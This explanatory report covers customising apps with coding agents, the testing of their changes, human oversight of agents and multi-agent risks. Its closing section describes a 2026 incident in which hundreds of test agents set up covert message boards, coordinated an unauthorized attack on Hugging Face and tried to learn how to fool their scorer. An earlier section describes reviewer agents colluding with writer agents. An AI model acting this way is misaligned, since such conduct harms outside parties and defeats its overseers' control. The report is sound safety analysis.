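Aladdin is worst at catching features that run but produce the wrong result, which the average doesn't show. Of the 64 faulty versions, 25 had this kind of fault, and when Wang and colleagues tested the comparison step by itself on these, it passed seven (28%). The treasurer would soon notice if a confirmation box never appeared, but she needs a test to catch a rent screen that opens normally and shows the wrong amount. Comparing the screen with an amount worked out from her sample accounts would be a better check.

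### Code that works but is not secure

Aladdin tests only whether the requested feature works, and a feature can do everything the user asked and still let an attacker in.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and had six agents rewrite it from a description that did not mention security. Each vulnerability became three tasks, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the program. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded. The researchers also gave four of the models the same tasks with one added sentence asking for secure code.

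| Model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | Not tested |

Every task behind these figures came from a place where a security mistake had already occurred, and the selection favoured hard cases, so the figures do not show that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. *SecureVibeBench* (2025), which also used real vulnerabilities, reported a similar 23.8% for its best agent on 105 tasks in C and C++.

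The reminder is easy to add and helped three of the four models a great deal, so a developer should always include it. But it did little for the faults that the agents handled worst. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts produced code that worked and was secure when the danger was a memory error, which careful programmers habitually prevent. Only 0.7% did when the danger was revealing information that the program should have withheld. The agent can't work out from the code who may see what, so somebody has to state it in the request, for example "volunteers who record receipts must not see donors' addresses".

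An agent's own tests give little protection. In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature that imports settings from an archive of files. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a problem with damaged archives, and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked. But none of its checks tried a hostile archive, and it failed all four security tests because such an archive could make the program create files on the server.

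The security of a personal version also depends on the program it changes. According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), all five agents tested on C and C++ programs wrote much less secure code when similar code elsewhere in the program was insecure. A maker should therefore fix known security weaknesses in the main app before agents extend it for individual users.

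### Why a second agent is a weak check

A maker could have a second agent review each change. How much this helps depends on whether the two agents miss the same faults. If each misses a share p of all faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent (ρ = 0), 4% of faults get past both. If the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.5, the share rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. Out of 1,000 faults, the first reviewer misses 200, and the second would catch 160 of those if the misses are independent but only 80 if ρ is 0.5.

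The counts from Wu and colleagues give a rough idea of the correlation for security. Claude Fable 5 wrote secure, working code for 113 of the 450 tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol for 111, and both succeeded on 62 of the same tasks. The correlation is 0.41, even though the models come from different companies. If the failures of all six models had been independent, we would expect about 107 tasks that none of them solved securely, but there were 252. These models were writing code, and the failures of agents that review code might overlap less.

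Models also make similar mistakes outside programming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though some of this correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely event makes every forecaster wrong at once. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors were more strongly correlated.

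Agents also made many mistakes in studies of reviewing itself. When Cuadron and Gupta asked agents whether a finished piece of code was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer. Song also could not confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited.

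The choice of reviewer can even make the code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), the reviewer could change the draft:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts nearly as well as Claude reviewed them, so using a different model as the reviewer added little. A reviewer should report faults without changing the code, and the maker should rerun the tests after any repair.

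Changing what the second agent sees is easier than changing the model. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five smaller models and had the same models write tests for them. Tests written after the code, in the same conversation, caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. A model that has seen the code tends to write tests that match it. The agent that tests the treasurer's app should therefore get her request and her worked answers, and write its tests before it sees any code. Since even these tests missed three quarters of the faults, checks that don't depend on a model, such as comparing the app's total with the bank statement, remain the most valuable.

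### Testing the features nobody asked to change

Adding a confirmation box to the app could accidentally change how it adds up expenses. Regression tests check for such errors by rerunning the old features after a change. Agents need these tests because their changes often break working features. Cuadron and Gupta had each agent carry out 20 requests in a row on the same program, starting a new conversation for each request. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, a later request broke something that had worked. The agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures, and requests failed about twice as often when the program was already broken.

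The treasurer's tenth change is therefore riskier than her first unless somebody has checked the nine before it. The system should run every test after each change and should not start the next change until they all pass. Even reporting only that something had failed, and allowing one attempt at repair, raised from 51% to 59% the share of 20-request chains that ended with every test passing. In some chains the repairs also broke working features, so the system should run every test again after a repair.

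Personal versions make regression testing harder because the correct behaviour differs between users. The main app may have a test which confirms that an expense disappears as soon as the user presses "delete". That test should fail in the treasurer's version, which shows a confirmation box first. If the maker ignores failures in personal builds, it will miss real faults, but if it requires every test to pass, it can never release the confirmation box. The agent should list the tests it expects to fail before it writes any code. The maker can then replace each of them with a test of the new behaviour and treat any other failure as a fault.

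A maker cannot test every combination of changes in advance. With 20 features that users can switch on or off, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. The maker can feasibly test the combinations that people use. It can also test all 190 pairs of features, which would catch the faults that arise when two features interfere with each other.

Investigating false alarms may take more work than running the tests. Aladdin takes about four minutes per build, so one machine could test 120,000 builds (monthly updates for 10,000 users) in around 8,200 hours, or just under a year. But it wrongly rejected 15 of the 80 correct versions. At that rate, it would reject about 22,500 builds a year even if all were correct, and a person would have to look into each one. The maker can avoid most of this work by saving the test script once someone has confirmed that it works, and rerunning it after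 each update instead of having a model write a new one.

### Trying the new version and taking it back

Before the treasurer relies on the new version, the system should test it on a copy of her real accounts as well as on made-up expenses. The copy needs the same protection as the original, and the system should delete it after the test. No agent needs to see the copy, because an ordinary program can repeat last month's actions in both the old and the new version, with email and payments disconnected, and compare the results. Adding the confirmation box should leave every balance unchanged. A new way of counting restricted grants should change only the totals that depend on those grants, and the treasurer can check them one by one.

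She also needs a way to return to the old version. Reinstalling the old app is easy, but the new version may have changed her data. Suppose she enters 40 expenses in the new version, each with a new label for the grant that paid for it. If the old app can't read the labels, it may fail to open the accounts. If she restores a copy of her data from before the change, she loses the 40 expenses. The agent should store the labels separately, where the old app will ignore them. The maker can test this before release by entering a few expenses in the new version, going back to the old one and checking that they are still there.

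A rollback cannot undo emails or payments that have already gone out, so a change to anything that sends money or messages needs a longer trial. It also helps if the treasurer makes the change in a quiet month.

The system should keep a record of every change, outside the reach of the agents that make them:

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The request in the treasurer's own words | Checking later whether the change did what she wanted |
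| The app version, the agent and model, and the altered code | Finding other builds with the same fault |
| The tests, their results and the failures expected | Showing what somebody checked and what nobody did |
| Who approved the change, and when | Establishing responsibility |
| How to undo it, and the date of the last successful trial | Acting quickly when something goes wrong |

The second row matters most to a maker with thousands of personal builds. If one build has a security flaw, the maker can search the records for other builds in which the same model made a similar change.

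### Who answers for harm

The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) makes manufacturers and some other businesses liable for damage that defective products, including software, cause to people. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

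A personal version may count as what the directive calls a substantial modification. Product safety rules may define this term for a particular kind of product. Where they don't, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. DataGuidance, a legal information service, explains that software updates and an AI system's continued learning can count, and that the law then treats the modified product as newly released. A change made in 2027 could therefore bring an app sold in 2025 under the new rules.

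Adding a confirmation box is unlikely to qualify, since it makes the app safer, but changing how one user's diabetes app calculates insulin doses very likely would.

The app's maker remains responsible for any personal build it produces. Anyone else who substantially modifies the app outside the maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer. A consultant who sells altered copies of an open-source app could be in this position. The definition of a manufacturer that DataGuidance quotes also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so an organisation whose own agent rewrites a program might be liable for an injury to someone else. It is unclear how courts will treat the company that supplied the agent.

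The directive would do little for the treasurer. It compensates only individual people, so it would not cover a charity that overspent because of a wrong total. If her charity is in Great Britain, the directive is not part of the law there. She would have to rely on her contract with the app's maker, which may exclude such losses, and the trustees would still have to account for the restricted money. Before she accepts a personal build, she should ask the maker to state in writing who pays if the figure for rent is wrong.

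## Keeping a person in charge of the agents

A rent screen can pass every test and still be the wrong thing to build, and agents that worked well last month can fail on a new request. Someone has to notice these problems and step in. Oversight is what people do to direct, watch, correct and stop agents before, during and after their work. The treasurer of a small charity has little attention to spare for it, so she needs to know where her attention helps most.

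### What developers do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, most of them daily. They grouped what the developers did into four forms of oversight:

| Form | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, ran it in a closed environment | Some never changed the default settings, and several felt they had little control |
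| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the job into small tasks, wrote the most important piece of code themselves | They could not tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
| Watching during the work | Glanced at the log, noticed when a run took unusually long | An agent that had gone wrong seldom recovered after a correction, so they started again |
| Review afterwards | Compared the old and new code, ran tests, asked another model for a verdict | They hadn't written the code, and every repair meant reviewing it all again |

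One developer learned to plan with agents after leaving one to work alone. The agent made an important technical decision, then lost track of it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the project.

Developers rarely watched agents at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers had already divided their jobs into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. Someone who hands over a whole annual report can't rely on small tasks to limit how much work goes unwatched.

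The developers discussed review more than any other form of oversight, and they had found four ways to shorten it. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes. They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know; one developer shipped a feature written in a programming language that was new to them. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

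A passing test is good evidence that the code works if the treasurer supplied the expected answer, but weak evidence if the agent chose both the test and the answer. One developer argued that if people checked the tests carefully enough, nobody would need to read the code, which would help the treasurer, who can't read it. But a test covers only what somebody thought to test, and agents often write the tests themselves. Kimi-K3's settings importer, for example, worked as intended but was open to attack.

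Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All the developers were experienced with agents, so people with less expertise probably face greater difficulties.

### Planning with several agents and interrupting them

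*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that supports most of these forms of oversight. The prototype uses several agents to browse the web, run code and handle files.

Suppose the treasurer asks it to find the reporting rules of each of her charity's funders and submit a form to one of them. The system shows her its plan before starting, and she can edit it, for example by limiting the search to the funders' own websites. While the agents work, she can take over the browser to log in or correct a mistake, then hand it back. Before an action she could not undo, such as submitting the form, an "action guard" stops the agents until she approves. She can also run several jobs at once and return to each when it needs her input.

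Microsoft evaluated the prototype on standard tasks, with simulated and real users, and in safety tests, and concluded that it could make work with agents safer and more efficient. Users in a later study, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, wanted more control than the prototype gave them. When an action guard called them back, they wanted to be able to propose an alternative as well as accept or reject the action. They also wanted to go back to a faulty step, change it and continue from there.

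*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a display for supervising a larger group of agents that separates goals from tasks. "Have a confirmed ticket under $400" is a goal, and searching for flights is a task that serves it. The orchestrator turns the user's request into a tree of goals, which she can edit before any work starts. The display then shows progress towards each goal and hides the individual tasks unless she opens them.

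A verifier checks each goal against conditions that a program can test. It reports whether the agents have met the goal, along with a score:

S = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

Hard conditions are requirements, soft conditions are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. A user should look at the verdict before the score, because a plan that misses a requirement can outscore one that meets them all. If λ is 0.5, a plan that meets three of four requirements and every preference scores 1.25, while one that meets every requirement and no preferences scores 1.

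When two goals conflict, such as catching a flight and seeing a show that ends after it leaves, the display marks both and suggests fixes. The orchestrator pauses only the affected agents. In the treasurer's case, work on the trustee's report could continue during a dispute over one grant in the donor's report, as long as the system correctly records which reports mention that grant. Zhou has not yet evaluated the design with users, so the work doesn't yet show that it helps people supervise agents better.

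### Errors that people miss

A plan, an action guard and a stop button are useful only if the person notices that something is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI or its records of finished jobs.

In the first study, each person had agents do three jobs at once: add a pizza to an online order, collect every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong.

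The mistakes were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium jobs, the agents couldn't find the price of a youth ticket, so they estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items but the basket held only two, and the user believed the log.

The full record would have exposed many of these errors, but people found it long and repetitive. Several looked only at the final answer, or opened the record only when the answer seemed unlikely. People also changed their minds about what counted as correct. One person who had asked for every tuna recipe accepted five out of six. That choice is reasonable only if the reviewer knows that one is missing.

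### Three ways to summarise the record

The researchers then designed three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum membership didn't need to cover guests. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used the displays to judge whether finished answers were correct.

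| Display | Correct judgements, all answers | Correct judgements, wrong answers only | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 57% | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 63% | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 77% | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it makes the process easy to follow but leaves out the details where the errors are. For example, an agent can open the right page on the right website but copy the wrong price. The specification draws attention to the result, though some people found it confusing without an explanation of how the agent reached it.

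Each display had its own three questions, so some of the differences between displays may come from the questions. People were also thinking aloud, so they took longer than they would in ordinary use. Still, people liked the assumptions, which helped some of them find errors. On average, people liked the specification most and the full record least, but the eight people who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put the full record first.

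### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the outcome was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking one took the reader to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

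| Measure | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time when people correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new display than with the ordinary record. The reported averages imply that they caught no more errors, identifying 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both cases. The improvement came entirely from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers.

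The researchers report the effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the result is compatible with a real improvement or a modest decline. The effect on confidence in missed errors was 0.85, but its interval, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. Participants could use the web to redo the work themselves, which may have narrowed the accuracy gap between the displays.

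The ticks are one likely cause of the misplaced confidence. The researchers added them by hand from the agent's own record, so the reader saw a green tick if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

A display built from the agents' own reports makes those reports easier to read but no more likely to be true. This applies to progress bars, activity feeds, plain-language summaries and diagrams of agents passing work to each other. Users will probably say they like the display and feel in control, because it has saved them time. A developer who relies on a satisfaction survey would therefore approve the display, even though it makes missed errors harder to recover from because confident users have less reason to look again.

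A better test is to plant known errors in finished work and count how many of them people catch. The display should also show, next to each claim, evidence that didn't come from the agents. The treasurer, for example, would see the bank's figure beside the report's balance, with a tick only if a program has compared the two.

### When a website misleads the agent and its supervisor

An agent may also visit websites that use "dark patterns", layouts and wording designed to push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built test websites with 16 such designs. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised eight performed by Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. They watched recordings of Operator, which they could pause, allow to continue or skip if they disagreed with its actions.

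People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising on ten of the designs, equally often on four and less often on two. The paper's text claims an improvement on 14, which counts the four ties. These are six of the designs:

| Design | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
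| Pressure to disclose personal information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Misleading claims about what other people chose | 100.0% | 90.9% |

Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the two declines could be due to chance. Some of the gains also come from the agent itself. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five, which are the first five in the table. Supervised runs avoided the manipulation at least 90% of the time on those 11 designs, but only 25% to 82% of the time on the other five.

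Supervision still helped on four of those five. People often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This protected them even when they hadn't spotted the trick, but it left the task undone.

Their attention also narrowed to what the agent was doing. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One accepted its choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised the bags might be too small. Others struggled to follow the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen at once, and 13 people said they had to guess why it had made a choice.

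A request for approval should therefore describe the decision, including what the agent saw and rejected. For example, if an agent is registering the charity on a funder's website, asking "Accept the terms and continue?" encourages the treasurer to agree without thinking. She can make an informed choice if the agent instead says, "This form has a box, already ticked, that shares your donors' details with other organisations. Should I untick it?" However, an agent can't ask about a box it has overlooked, so the treasurer, not the agent, should complete forms that disclose personal data.

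### How often to ask

An agent that checks with the user after every step wastes the user's time, but checking only at the end can waste the agent's work. For long jobs in which each step depends on the earlier ones, a simple model gives a sensible interval between checks.

Suppose a check takes the user c seconds, each step fails with probability p, and redoing a step takes r seconds. If she checks after every k steps, the checks cost c/k seconds per step. A failure spoils the steps that follow it, up to the next check. On average it occurs about halfway through the interval, so the agent has to redo about k/2 steps. The expected cost per step is

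C(k) = c/k + prk/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −c/k² + pr/2, equals zero, which gives

k = √(2c/(pr))

With a 30-second check, a 2% failure rate and 60 seconds to redo a step, the best interval k is √(60/1.2), or about 7 steps. Checking and rework then take about 8.5 seconds per step, compared with 30.6 seconds when checking after every step and 13.5 when checking after every 20. Any interval from five to ten steps takes nine seconds or less per step, so a rough estimate of the failure rate is good enough. Because of the square root, an agent that fails a quarter as often needs half as many checks.

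In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a more detailed model from watching eight people use agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, they usually searched the record from the beginning for the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it and waited for it to redo the rest. The simple rule ignores the time spent searching. If inspecting one step takes d seconds, replacing r with r + d corrects for this. Ten seconds per step would shorten the interval from 7.1 steps to 6.5.

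Their model also allows each step its own failure rate and time requirements. It works backwards from the end of the job and, for each starting point, finds the next check that minimises the expected time remaining. In a five-step example where the first two steps each fail 30% of the time and the others 10% to 15%, a user who has confirmed the first step should check again after the second, third and fifth. A user who checks at fixed intervals can't concentrate on the risky steps in this way.

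Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with one check at the end. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks. These checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late, because the final check would soon have caught it anyway.

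The saving is probably smaller in real use. Every task in the comparison contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers assumed for each step (87.5% to 93%), the agent would complete about a third of tasks without an error. Intermediate checks just add time to those tasks.

Both models measure mistakes by the time it takes to repair them, but an email to the wrong person or a payment that the bank won't return can't be repaired. A check every seven steps might come six steps after the email has gone. A person needs to approve each such action immediately beforehand, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions but leave them to future work.

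For a single irreversible action, the system can weigh the interruption against the expected harm, as it does with questions about preferences. If the chance of error is 2% and approval takes 30 seconds, asking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would do more harm than losing 25 minutes. If the person catches only about half of the mistakes, as in Grunde-McLaughlin's final study, the threshold rises to about 46 minutes. The harm from emailing a donor's private details to the wrong person would easily exceed both thresholds.

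### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. Under the article, this person should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

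The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is AI built into products that an outside body must already check for safety, such as certain medical devices and lifts. The second is AI used for listed purposes, including recruitment, education, credit scoring, access to public benefits and law enforcement. Multi-agent systems have no category of their own, so whether one is high-risk depends on what its agents are used for.

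These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action an agent takes, or say how often approval is needed. Users could have a stop button and a clear activity record and still be unable to catch errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues also expect tension between the law and the shortcuts developers take under pressure. A provider preparing for 2027 would have a stronger case if it could show how many planted errors its users had found.

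The treasurer's bookkeeping is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the Act may not apply if her charity operates only in Great Britain. A charity in the EU that used the same agents to rank job applicants would have to consider Article 14.

### The treasurer's approvals

The treasurer should spend most of her attention on the few decisions that affect many others, and on those she can't reverse:

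| When | What she decides | What the system should show her |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agents start | Which records they may use and who may receive a report | A short list, which the system enforces through its permissions |
| After they propose a plan | Whether they have understood the request | Her own words, the agents' assumptions and a worked answer |
| During the work | Which of two meanings she intended | The amount each meaning would produce |
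| Before they write the reports | Whether the shared figures are right | Each figure beside the ledger or bank statement |
| Before a report leaves the charity | Whether to send it | The final file, the recipient's full address and the changes since she last read it |

The person in charge doesn't need to watch the agents constantly, but she should be able to stop them with one button. Stopping them should also cancel any work the orchestrator has already passed to other agents.

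The seven-step rule suits a job such as reorganising five years of accounts, where a mistake in one year's closing balance carries into the next. It doesn't suit the larger charity's 300 grant letters, because an error in one letter doesn't affect the others. Stopping every seven letters would interrupt the treasurer 42 times without saving any rework. She can review them together at the end, starting with the largest grants and those whose wording the agents marked as unclear.

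Her confirmation box for deleted expenses has the same weakness as any other approval. If she deletes 20 expenses a week, she will soon press "confirm" without reading. The box should name the expense and the amount, and the app should keep deleted items for 30 days. She could then reverse a mistaken deletion in a few seconds, and the box would matter much less. If an agent asks for too many approvals, the developer should look for actions that an undo function could make harmless, and require approval only for the rest.

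## Conflict, collusion and unplanned cooperation among agents

Suppose an expense app has 10,000 users, and each user's agent checks once a minute whether the app has changed. One agent's checks are harmless, but together the agents send about 167 requests a second, which could overload the maker's server. A developer who tested only one agent would not see the problem. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. In July 2025 they described the governance of such groups as a new field with no established standards.

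### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it together. One of the treasurer's agents might record a grant deadline as 05/04, meaning 5 April, and another might read it as 4 May and send the report a month late. Hammond and colleagues produced a similar clash with two driving models. One had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

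Agents are in conflict when they have different goals and end up with a result that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for the rest. For example, a trustee's agent and an auditor's agent are in conflict if they keep undoing each other's edits to a report. Agents with the same owner, such as a charity's fundraising agent and its accounts agent, could clash in the same way.

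Collusion is cooperation between agents that people did not want. For example, a system that prepares reports for a treasurer might use one agent to write them and another to find faults in them. If the developer scores both agents by how many reports pass, the reviewer may learn to stop objecting. The reviewer could also miss a fault because it runs on the same model as the writer, which would give the treasurer the same bad report but would not be collusion.

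Collusion can arise without anyone planning it. Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations that began adopting price-setting programs in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high. A developer can reduce the risk that a reviewing agent will collude by scoring it on how many planted faults it finds rather than how many reports pass.

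### When two users' agents edit one report

The trustee has asked her agent for a two-page report, and the auditor has asked his for one in which he can trace every figure. Both agents can edit the same file, so the trustee's agent cuts the list of receipts and the auditor's agent puts it back, each correctly serving its user. If each edit takes five minutes, they will make 144 edits between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. The edits could also damage the text, as happened over long runs of edits in the stress test by Laban and colleagues.

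Invented scores out of ten show why this counts as a conflict:

| Result | Value to the trustee | Value to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page report only | 9 | 2 |
| Twenty-page report only | 3 | 9 |
| Agents undo each other's edits until the deadline | 2 | 2 |
| A short and a full version of the same accounts | 9 | 9 |

The endless editing is worse for the trustee than the two-page report and no better for the auditor. Choosing between the short and the long report would be a trade-off if the charity could produce only one, but allowing two versions removes that trade-off.

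Better models may not prevent such conflicts. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents communicate and reason better, but conflict comes from differences in what the users want. A capable agent may even make conflict worse. If the auditor's agent learns that the trustee's agent halves whatever it adds, it can add 20 pages to keep ten. The developer should therefore have both agents list what their users need before either starts editing.

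**Separate views of one agreed source** work well when users disagree about length, order or wording. Both views use the locked figures that the treasurer has approved, and each agent can change only its own user's version. Separate views don't help when users dispute a fact, such as whether a funder has agreed to extend a grant, or when a regulator requires a single document. A short version can also mislead by leaving out facts, so both versions should include the same required facts.

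**A fixed order of authority** can settle conflicts when no person is available to decide. The order could put accounting rules first, then the funders' conditions, the treasurer's instructions, and finally the readers' preferences. It should rank requirements rather than people, because if the auditor's agent always won, every report would grow to 20 pages. An agent that claims an accounting rule supports its edit should have to cite the rule. Otherwise it could present any preference as a requirement. In this case the auditor's agent should probably leave comments instead of editing the report, because an auditor who rewrites a report would be checking his own work.

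**Referral to the people concerned** is the right choice when the agents disagree about a fact or about what the charity should disclose. The treasurer sees both versions of the passage and what each would mean for the reader. Referring every small edit to her could take as much of her time as writing the report herself. A program can limit referrals by counting reversals. If one agent makes an edit, the other reverses it, and the first tries again, the program locks the passage and asks her to decide.

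For the annual report, the system should use separate views by default, apply the fixed order to legal and funding requirements, and refer any remaining disagreements. This recommendation comes from reasoning about one case, so a developer should test it on a charity's past disagreements before relying on it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization.

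OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text by exploiting a particular weakness. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and some had enough budget to work for days. Many of the tasks were impossible, which the designers had not intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

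Agents found they could leave messages in a shared service and used it as a message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
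| 7–8 July | Tests restart after OpenAI rebuilds the service, and agents set up new message boards |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many agents stop running at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | An alarm alerts OpenAI, which traces the attack to its own agents and says so publicly |

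The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI says the main cause included agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the hidden text but expected the scorer to reject it because they had not obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the text was obtained, and the attack gained them nothing.

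The agents divided the work among themselves. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, though some only briefly.

Many of the agents' traces show that they recognised the attack as outside their task. A few refused to join, but the agents' checks on one another were unreliable. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed it and the first complied. A different agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, then went ahead when none came. OpenAI describes an agent that held back because nobody had authorised it to attack Hugging Face, but continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

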